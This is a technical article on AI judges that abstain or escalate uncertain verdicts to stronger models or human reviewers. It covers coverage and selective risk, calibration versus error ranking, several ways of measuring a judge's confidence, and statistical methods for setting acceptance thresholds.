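# AI judges that abstain or escalate to humans when they are unsure

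## What it means for an AI judge to abstain or escalate

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another model. Developers use AI judges to compare successive versions of a chatbot, rank models on leaderboards and produce preference data for training other models. Most often, the judge is given a preference pair, which is one prompt with two candidate answers, and picks the better answer. Human annotators can do the same work, but they can't get through a million pairs every time a model changes, as an AI judge can. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $12 per 1,000 judgments.

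AI judges make mistakes. On 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, GPT-6 Astra chose the answer that the benchmark marks as better 92.5% of the time. A judge that must always answer presents its wrong verdicts in the same form as its right ones, so users cannot tell them apart. One remedy is to let the judge abstain, giving no verdict on a doubtful case. Another is to let it escalate the case to a stronger judge or a human reviewer.

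Researchers usually decide whether a judge's verdict is wrong by comparing it with human judgments. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) counts a verdict as correct when it matches the choice of most human annotators. For questions with a factual answer, researchers compare the verdict with a reference instead. Either kind of label can be mistaken, so a judge's measured error rate partly reflects errors in the labels. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a decision-only judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. One team member, who saw neither the labels nor the judges' outputs, rechecked a sample of the items that either judge had been marked wrong on. On HaluEval, a benchmark of factual answers, 24 of the 26 items that both judges had been marked wrong on had labels that the evidence did not support.

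### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

To abstain on the right cases, a judge needs a confidence score for each verdict, meant to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. The score may be the probability the model assigns to its own answer, a figure the model gives when asked, or the rate at which repeated verdicts agree. The operator picks a threshold, and the system accepts verdicts that score at or above it and withholds or escalates the rest.

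Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts the judge's verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted verdicts.

coverage = accepted verdicts ÷ all verdicts

selective risk = wrong accepted verdicts ÷ accepted verdicts

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same definitions as averages over all the cases a system might receive. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts its verdict on case x and 0 if it does not, and ℓ be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is E[g(x)], and selective risk is E[ℓ · g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)]. Some papers on AI judges call selective risk the "false discovery rate".

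Suppose a judge returns ten verdicts with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.53, and the verdicts at 0.91, 0.66 and 0.53 are wrong. The trade-off between coverage and selective risk depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 accepts six verdicts, one of them wrong, which gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of one in six.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
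|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Accepting all ten verdicts means accepting all three errors, while the strictest threshold removes the errors but leaves seven cases undecided. Between these extremes, a higher threshold does not always lower the risk. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the risk, because it removes two correct verdicts and keeps the wrong one at 0.91. Only a very strict threshold removes such a confident error. With only ten verdicts, a single error also changes the risk by many points, so serious systems choose the threshold by a statistical procedure on a larger set of human-labelled cases.

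Real results follow much the same pattern but change more gradually. Li and colleagues pooled 4,850 verdicts by JEV from three benchmarks. A threshold of 0.9 would accept 3,744 of them, a coverage of 77%. JEV was right on 94.7% of the accepted verdicts and 67.7% of the others. Its selective risk was therefore 5.3%, compared with an error rate of about 11.5% without abstention.

### Calibration and ranking are separate properties

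There are two ways for a confidence to be good, and they are easy to confuse. One is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A judge is perfectly calibrated if, among the verdicts to which it gives 80% confidence, exactly 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

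ECE = Σ (group size ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The verdicts in the ten-verdict example can be split into two groups, the six with confidence above 0.8 and the other four. The first group has an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.83, and the second has an average confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.50. The judge is overconfident in both groups, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, is 0.10.

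The other property is error ranking, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

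Suppose a judge reports 0.9 confidence in every verdict and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its correct and incorrect verdicts all have the same confidence. A threshold of 0.9 or below accepts every verdict, and any higher threshold accepts none. If people can check only a tenth of the cases, the judge's confidence scores give the operator no better way to choose them than at random.

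Calibration can also improve without changing which verdicts are accepted. Squaring every confidence in the ten-verdict example turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.53 into 0.28, and with the same two groups the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The order of the verdicts stays the same, so a threshold of 0.64 (the square of 0.8) accepts the same six verdicts, with the same error among them. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue more generally that a correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the accepted cases, and therefore the selective risk, unchanged at any given coverage.

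Rabanser and Papernot measure the loss from bad ordering by comparing a judge with an ideal one that accepts all its correct verdicts before any wrong one. The judge in the example is right seven times in ten, so with perfect ordering it could reach 70% coverage with no errors. Its actual selective risk at that coverage is one in seven. In experiments on image classifiers, they found that temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved ECE but left this gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, narrowed the gap most.

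For AI judges too, the better-calibrated measure of confidence can be worse at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared two measures of confidence in the same verdicts, which the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B gave on pairs from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The confidence that the model stated when asked had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. The probability that it assigned to its chosen answer had a higher ECE, 0.185, but a much better AUROC, 0.741. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore favor the stated confidence, which is useless for deciding which verdicts to escalate.

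Stated confidence has since become much better at ranking. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485, while Li and colleagues measured 0.894 for the probabilities that GPT-6 Astra reports. The comparison is rough because the samples and prompts differ. Calibration has not always improved as much. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding (the point of law that a case decided) or abstain when none of the options was correct. In 60% of the items with no correct option, it picked one anyway, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its ECE was 0.29, which is very poor. Yet abstaining when confidence was below 0.90 cut the wrong picks to about the level achieved by using a specialised decision model to check the answers. The stated confidence was much too high but still ranked answers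 well enough to be useful, provided that somebody used labelled data to find the right threshold.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option dates back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which studied machines that read printed characters, some of them damaged by worn print or blurred by device noise. Chow let the machine reject a character and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The resulting rule is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold.

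We can calculate that threshold from the costs of a wrong verdict and a rejection. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Accepting a verdict that is right with probability p costs 1 − p on average, which is no more than the cost of rejecting it when p is at least 1 − c. If a human check costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8. This calculation doesn't require labelled cases.

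Calibration matters because Chow's rule treats the confidence as a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.9 for four open models from 2024 used as judges. This would give at most 10% error if the confidences were accurate, but on MT-Bench 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

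El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its present name, selective classification, and made the trade-off between risk and coverage its main subject. They also proved that for some data, any method that guarantees zero errors must reject every case, even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability. On the image benchmark ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, at a coverage of almost 60%. The method only requires confidence scores to rank the cases coherently, not to be true probabilities. *Deep Neural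 Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which an operator fixes the coverage, perhaps because reviewers have limited hours, and minimises the risk.

The work above does not account for who handles the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) did so in *Predict Responsibly* and called their approach learning to defer. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising a non-pigmented form of the disease. Chow's rule would send those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should keep the case despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues showed that the older reject option is the special case in which the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that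 when only accuracy counts, the ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A judge with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.65 should thus keep a case if the available reviewer has a 60% chance of being right.

Abstaining well requires only an estimate of how reliable the AI judge's own verdict is, while escalating well also requires an estimate of how reliable the next judge or reviewer would be on the same case.

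### From the first verdict to a human reviewer

The first judge, usually a cheap one, returns a verdict and a confidence score for each case. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the verdict and closes the case. At a threshold of 0.9, about three quarters of JEV's cases would close at this stage.

Some systems judge uncertain cases a second time. Those of Jung and colleagues and of Li and colleagues send the case to a stronger model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same model again, but first searches the web for the question and adds the results to the prompt. The new verdict must meet its own threshold. On the 1,106 cases that JEV would have escalated, GPT-6 Astra was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 67.7% for JEV. The improvement is limited because cases that are hard for a weak judge tend to be hard for a strong one too.

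A case that also fails the last threshold should go to a person, whose decision becomes the verdict. In published experiments, such cases rarely reach a person. Li and colleagues treat GPT-6's decision as final. Jung and colleagues' algorithm leaves undecided cases out of its results. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* flags them "for human review", but according to a footnote, no such review took place and the flag only marks cases excluded from automated evaluation.

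## How a judge's confidence is measured

The confidence attached to the first judge's verdict, a single number, determines whether a case stops there or moves on. Researchers measure it in six main ways, some of which take one call to the model and others ten. Some methods work through an API, which lets companies sell access to a model without handing it over. Others need the probabilities the model computes for each word, or its internal activations.

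| Method | Source of the number | Judge calls per verdict | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | Probability the model gives to its chosen label | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A figure the model writes | 1 | Text output only |
| Repeated sampling | Agreement among repeated verdicts | About 10 | Text output only |
| Simulated Annotators | Average over prompts with different annotators' examples | 5 | Token probabilities, some labelled examples |
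| Bidirectional Preference Entropy | Average over both answer orders | 2 | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations | 1 | The model itself, about 4,000 labelled verdicts |

### The probability of the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the operator reads the logits of those two tokens at the point where the verdict comes and turns them into probabilities:

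p(A) = exp(logit of A) ÷ [exp(logit of A) + exp(logit of B)]

The confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). It depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The model has to compute this figure anyway, so using it adds no computation.

Confidence of this kind usually helps rank verdicts by how likely they are to be correct but overstates that likelihood. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena (a collection of users' votes) and measured AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.80 and ECEs from 0.09 to 0.24. Jung and colleagues found a worse result for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its verdict probabilities on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, had an AUROC of 0.457, which is slightly worse than chance at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones.

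Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before its verdict can make the verdict probabilities a poor measure of confidence. By the time the model reaches the verdict, its explanation already favours one answer, so that verdict gets a probability close to 1 even if the probabilities were nearly even at the start. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely the probability spreads over the possible verdicts. When the 2024 model GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench without explaining, the average standard deviation was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a brief explanation first, it fell to 0.002. Dropping the explanation did not reduce GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs, which was 90.5% without it and 88.6% with it. Weaker judges can depend heavily on explaining first. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small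 model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it had to pick an answer straight away.

Wang and colleagues also studied judges that score each answer from 1 to 9 instead of picking one. Suppose the most likely score for both answers is 7, but the first answer has more probability on 8 and the second has more on 6. The most likely scores tie, but the first answer has the higher probability-weighted average. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Over all models and settings, the average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gap between two averages is also a graded measure of confidence, unlike a win, tie or loss.

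### Confidence stated in words

An operator without access to token probabilities can ask the judge to state its confidence. Usually, the operator prompts the judge to choose an answer and add a confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues used a variant in which the judge returns a probability for every allowed label and writes no explanation. Both methods work with any API and add a few tokens to the output.

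The stated confidence of open models from 2024 was almost useless for finding errors. Badshah and colleagues tested it on four judges and three datasets and found AUROCs between 0.450 and 0.502 in all 12 combinations, which is around chance level or slightly below. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge that Jung and colleagues tested, did little better, with an AUROC of 0.550 on AlpacaEval and 0.548 on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

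*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 14 models, most of them from 2025. It used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The best-calibrated judges were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, with ECEs of 0.118 and 0.121. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.264, GPT-4o had 0.393, and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, had 0.742. Mistral-Nemo placed 89% of its verdicts within ten points of one end of the confidence scale, and only a fifth of those verdicts were right.

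These figures probably overstate the problem. Six of the 14 models scored below 50% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. Li and colleagues, also using 350 JudgeBench pairs, measured 71.7% accuracy for GPT-4.1, against the 63.1% that Tian and colleagues report. A strict scoring rule, such as one that counts a verdict as wrong if it changes when the answers swap places, would produce figures like these. Any accuracy lost to the scoring rule increases the measured overconfidence. For GPT-4.1, the 8.6-point difference would account for only about a third of its ECE.

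GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities ranked errors well on other benchmarks as well as RewardBench. In Li and colleagues' tests, their AUROC was 0.907 on JudgeBench, far better than JEV's 0.745, and 0.831 on HaluEval. When GPT-6 gave a probability of 0.9 or more, it was wrong 3.5% of the time on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench.

That does not hold for every recent model. The errors a threshold cannot catch are the confident ones, and Li and colleagues counted what share of each judge's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9:

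| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, an operator using Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench would send a third of the judge's errors for review and accept the other two-thirds. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the study's most accurate judge on RewardBench, at 94.3%. An operator who chooses a judge by accuracy alone can therefore end up with a poor first stage for an escalation system.

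Evidence from outside judging also shows wide variation between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The Brier score measures the result. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

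Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had web access and a minute per question. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but scored 0.121 at high. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences do not reflect self-knowledge alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that conclusion rests on two models whose scores are equal to three decimal places.

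Even a coarse confidence scale can separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the 69 cases it rated 5, and at about chance level on the cases it rated 2 or 3. Keeping only the cases rated 5 would make the labels more reliable, but the remaining comparisons would probably be mostly easy ones.

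### Repeated sampling

Another method that needs only the judge's text output is to ask the same question several times. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The operator runs the judge, say, ten times at a temperature of 0.7, takes the most frequent verdict and uses its share of the runs as the confidence. Eight votes for A and two for B give a confidence of 0.8 in A.

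Tian and colleagues compared this with stated confidence on the same JudgeBench pairs, and for eight of the models they also report verdict probabilities. Some of the results, with accuracy taken from the runs with stated confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten votes | ECE, verdict probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
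| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.305 | 0.144 | – |

Voting made calibration worse for nine of the 14 models, at ten times the cost. It detects only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge misreads a pair the same way every time, it gives the same wrong verdict ten times, and its confidence is 1. This seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy of 64% and gap of 35 points imply that its ten verdicts almost always agreed. Three of the five models that voting helped were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its outputs. These models write long reasoning before the verdict, which may make their verdicts more likely to vary between runs.

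Voting reveals even less about a judge's confidence when the judge is more stable. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests. When they reworded the instructions instead, 4 of 48 decisions changed. Varying the prompt can therefore reveal doubtful verdicts that repeating it would miss.

Semantic entropy is a refinement of sampling from work on question answering, where the same answer can come in many wordings. The operator samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

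entropy = −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group)

The entropy is zero when every response means the same thing and rises as the responses spread over more groups. With eight responses in one group and two in another, it is 0.50. If the judge can only answer A or B, the groups mostly match the two verdicts, so the entropy carries much the same information as the vote share. In line with this, Jung and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed mostly on a par with simpler measures, although it takes more computation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with stated confidence on JudgeBench, using seven judges that reason before they answer. Semantic entropy ranked errors better for three judges and worse for four.

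An operator can ask several different models instead of asking one model ten times. Tian and colleagues' simple majority vote across judges had 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.108, better on both measures than any single model using its stated confidence. They then gave the verdicts, confidences and explanations to one more model and asked it for a final verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the final model, accuracy rose to 86.3% and the ECE fell to 0.064. With GPT-4o, accuracy was only 49.7% and the ECE was 0.441, so the final model has to be good enough to weigh the others' explanations. The operator also pays for every judge on every case, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to settle most cases cheaply.

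### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues started from the way researchers check human evaluations. They collect several annotations per case and treat the result as reliable only when the annotators agree. Simulated Annotators imitates this with one model. The operator takes a few past judgments by one human annotator, puts them in the prompt as examples and asks the judge about the new pair. The operator then repeats this with examples from other annotators and averages the verdict probabilities:

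confidence = max over y of (1/N) × Σ p(y | pair, examples from annotator j)

Here y is a possible verdict, and the sum runs over the N annotators. Jung and colleagues used five annotators, each simulated by a prompt with five examples. If the five prompts assign answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.55, the average is 0.73, so the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.73. The method takes five calls with long prompts, and the operator needs access to the model's token probabilities.

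The gains were large for weak judges. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.374 with verdict probabilities to 0.075, and its AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632. For GPT-4-turbo, Jung and colleagues also tested what caused the gain. One variant gave every example the label most annotators chose, and another kept the example pairs but assigned their labels at random.

| GPT-4-turbo's confidence | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
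|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Random labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, yet they produce about 85% of the improvement in ECE over verdict probability on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR. Most of the calibration gain therefore comes from averaging over varied prompts, regardless of the labels in the examples. For ranking, random labels account for more than three quarters of the AUROC gain on AlpacaEval but almost none of it on TL;DR, where the real labels matter. Using individual annotators' labels instead of majority labels improves AUROC little or not at all. This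 is useful because many datasets have only one label per case, and the majority version can use those labels by giving each prompt a different set of examples.

### Averaging over both answer orders

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. The Bidirectional Preference Entropy of Badshah and colleagues deals with this by asking about each pair twice, once in each order. The operator computes the probability that the judge prefers a particular answer, say the first one, in the original order and again with the answers swapped. In the swapped prompt that answer carries the label B, so the operator has to read off the probability of B. The average of the two gives the verdict, and its entropy gives the uncertainty:

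p̄ = (p in original order + p in swapped order) ÷ 2

uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. It is highest, at 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5 and is zero when p̄ is 0 or 1.

A judge might give an answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. From the first order alone, the verdict looks safe, with an entropy of 0.20 nats. Averaging the two orders gives a probability of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.65 nats, which is close to the maximum. The average still favors the same answer, but the entropy is now high enough to escalate the case under almost any useful threshold.

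The score's usefulness comes from the averaging. Entropy falls as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ rises, so both rank the cases identically, and an operator can use the larger value instead. The score cannot distinguish a judge swayed by position from one that gives the answer a probability of 0.65 in both orders, although the first is biased and the second may be judging a pair on which people disagree.

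Badshah and colleagues, who use the score as the input to a threshold rule with a statistical guarantee, compared it with the alternatives. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, the judge with the largest gains, show ECE first and AUROC second:

| Measure | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.114 / 0.450 | 0.090 / 0.502 | 0.114 / 0.476 |
| Verdict probability, one order | 0.234 / 0.704 | 0.140 / 0.739 | 0.207 / 0.697 |
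| Agreement between the two orders' verdicts | 0.204 / 0.679 | 0.113 / 0.704 | 0.177 / 0.680 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.182 / 0.600 | 0.130 / 0.627 | 0.176 / 0.608 |
| Bidirectional Preference Entropy | 0.174 / 0.777 | 0.103 / 0.809 | 0.169 / 0.744 |

The bidirectional score beat the one-order probability on both ECE and AUROC for all four judges and all three datasets. It also beat a check on whether the two orders produce the same verdict, which uses the same two calls but ignores the strength of each preference. The gains varied widely, and for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge, AUROC rose by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The paper also describes the score as better calibrated than stated confidence, but stated confidence had the lower ECE in seven of the 12 judge-dataset combinations, although it ranked errors at chance level in all 12.

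The bidirectional score had a higher AUROC than Simulated Annotators in all six of Badshah and colleagues' comparisons, by between 0.055 and 0.182, but they tested only the two smallest judges. Their version of Simulated Annotators also counts votes among the five prompts, whereas Jung and colleagues average the probabilities. Five votes on two options can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so confidence takes just three values and many right and wrong verdicts tie. These ties may explain why Simulated Annotators ranked errors worse than the plain verdict probability in all six comparisons, the reverse of what Jung and colleagues found with every judge they tested. The bidirectional score clearly needs less computation, with two short calls instead of five long ones, but it has not yet been shown to rank errors better than the original, averaged version.

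Badshah and colleagues say their score does not suit judges whose probabilities are inaccessible, unless one approximates it. Li and colleagues approximated it by averaging the probabilities that judges stated in each order. On 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, averaging improved ranking most for Qwen3.5, whose AUROC rose by 0.14 to 0.833. AUROC rose by 0.10 to 0.875 for Qwen3.8 and by 0.09 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. JEV's ranking did not improve (0.863 before, 0.858 after), though its accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

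The difference comes from how confident each judge is when swapping the answers changes its verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 52% of its reversals, and Qwen3.5 did in 70%. Averaging turns these falsely confident verdicts into doubtful ones. Only 3 of JEV's 95 reversals reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 on a single call would have escalated the other 92. None of GPT-6's 23 reversals reached 0.9.

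### Linear probes on internal activations

All the methods so far work from the judge's output. A linear probe works from its activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues trained theirs in four steps:

1. Run the judge on labelled pairs, asking it to reason, to express any doubts in words and then to give a verdict.
2. Record the activations at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model.
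3. Mark each verdict as right (1) or wrong (0).
4. Fit a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts this mark with the lowest Brier score.

The probe was trained on 4,000 verdicts on pairs from PPE, a dataset that mixes human preferences with questions that have correct answers. Training it does not change the judge. The trained probe needs only one run of the judge and a trivial calculation, about a tenth of the computation needed to sample the judge ten times and take a vote.

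On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, the probes had the lowest ECE for all six judges in the main comparison. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe's ECE was 0.077, against 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.224 for majority voting. On RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes for all six judges, with an ECE of 0.045 against the probe's 0.067 for the same Llama judge. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes being conservative. Judges are right far more often on RewardBench, so their high stated confidence is close to their actual accuracy, while probes trained on harder cases predict too many errors. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a calibration correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

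The probes helped much less with ranking. On JudgeBench, the Llama judge's probe had an AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.580 for its stated confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the figures were 0.712 and 0.692. Probes had the highest AUROC for five of the seven judges, but never beat the next-best method by more than 0.02. A probe is therefore most useful when the confidence value itself matters, as in Chow's rule, and adds little when an operator only needs to find the most doubtful tenth of cases.

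The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while stated confidence used none. An operator with that many labels could use some of them to correct the stated figures, for example by replacing a stated 90% with the judge's actual accuracy on verdicts where it stated 90%. A fair test of what the activations add would compare the probes with these corrected figures. A probe is also specific to one version of one model, because retraining the judge can change what its activations represent.

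### Choosing a measure for a judge behind an API

Probes can't be used on a judge that is available only through an API, and often token probabilities can't be either. Tian and colleagues report verdict-probability results for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the API does return token probabilities and the judge answers without an explanation, the best-supported choice is to average them over both answer orders.

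When a judge returns only text, the evidence favours asking it for a probability for every possible verdict, with the answers shown in both orders, and averaging the results. Using both orders doubles the cost, from about $12 to $24 per 1,000 cases with GPT-6. Ten-sample voting would cost about $120 and often gives worse calibration. A single call may be enough with a judge like GPT-6, which seldom changes its verdict when the answers swap places and was never highly confident when it did.

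Decision-only services such as JEV return probabilities directly, so the operator needs no special prompt, but the wording of the question still affects the probability. When Li and colleagues asked JEV the same questions as a choice between two labels and as yes-or-no questions, the two probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A threshold of 0.9 set for one form could therefore accept different cases in the other, and Li and colleagues advise tuning the threshold for one fixed form.

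How well each method on this list works depends on the model, so an operator has to measure AUROC on labelled cases from their own task before relying on any of these numbers. They can then use the same cases to set the threshold.

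## Setting a threshold that guarantees human agreement

Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to disagree with people. The obvious method is to try many thresholds on the human-labelled cases, known as the calibration set, and keep the loosest one that meets this target. Jung and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4-turbo on three datasets. They split each dataset at random into calibration and test cases, chose a threshold on the calibration cases, and checked whether the accepted test verdicts met the target. They repeated this 1,000 times. They also tested setting the confidence threshold equal to the target agreement rate, and their own procedure, fixed-sequence testing. The table shows how often each method met the target.

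| Dataset | Target agreement | Threshold equal to target | Loosest threshold that fits | Fixed-sequence testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 0.1% | 54.4% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 2.4% | 56.5% | 90.2% |

Picking the loosest threshold that fits works about half the time. The calibration error at that threshold is only just within the limit, so the true error is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Setting the threshold equal to the target works even less often, because GPT-4-turbo's confidence overstates its agreement with people. The method in the last column succeeds more often mainly because it includes a safety margin, though it also uses a cascade of three judges.

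### The binomial upper bound

To work out the margin, Jung and colleagues start from the selective risk on the calibration set. With k disagreements among the n cases accepted at threshold λ, the observed rate is

R̂(λ) = k ÷ n

The operator cares about the true rate R(λ), which is the rate over all the cases the judge might meet. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, k follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing k or fewer disagreements when the true rate is R is

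P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

The higher the true rate, the less likely such a low count becomes. The upper bound is the highest true rate that could still produce a count this low with a probability of at least δ:

R̂⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

The operator chooses δ, the tolerated chance of failure, which Jung and colleagues set at 0.1. For a single threshold picked in advance, the true disagreement rate then exceeds the bound in at most 10% of calibration sets, because this happens only when a set contains unusually few disagreements.

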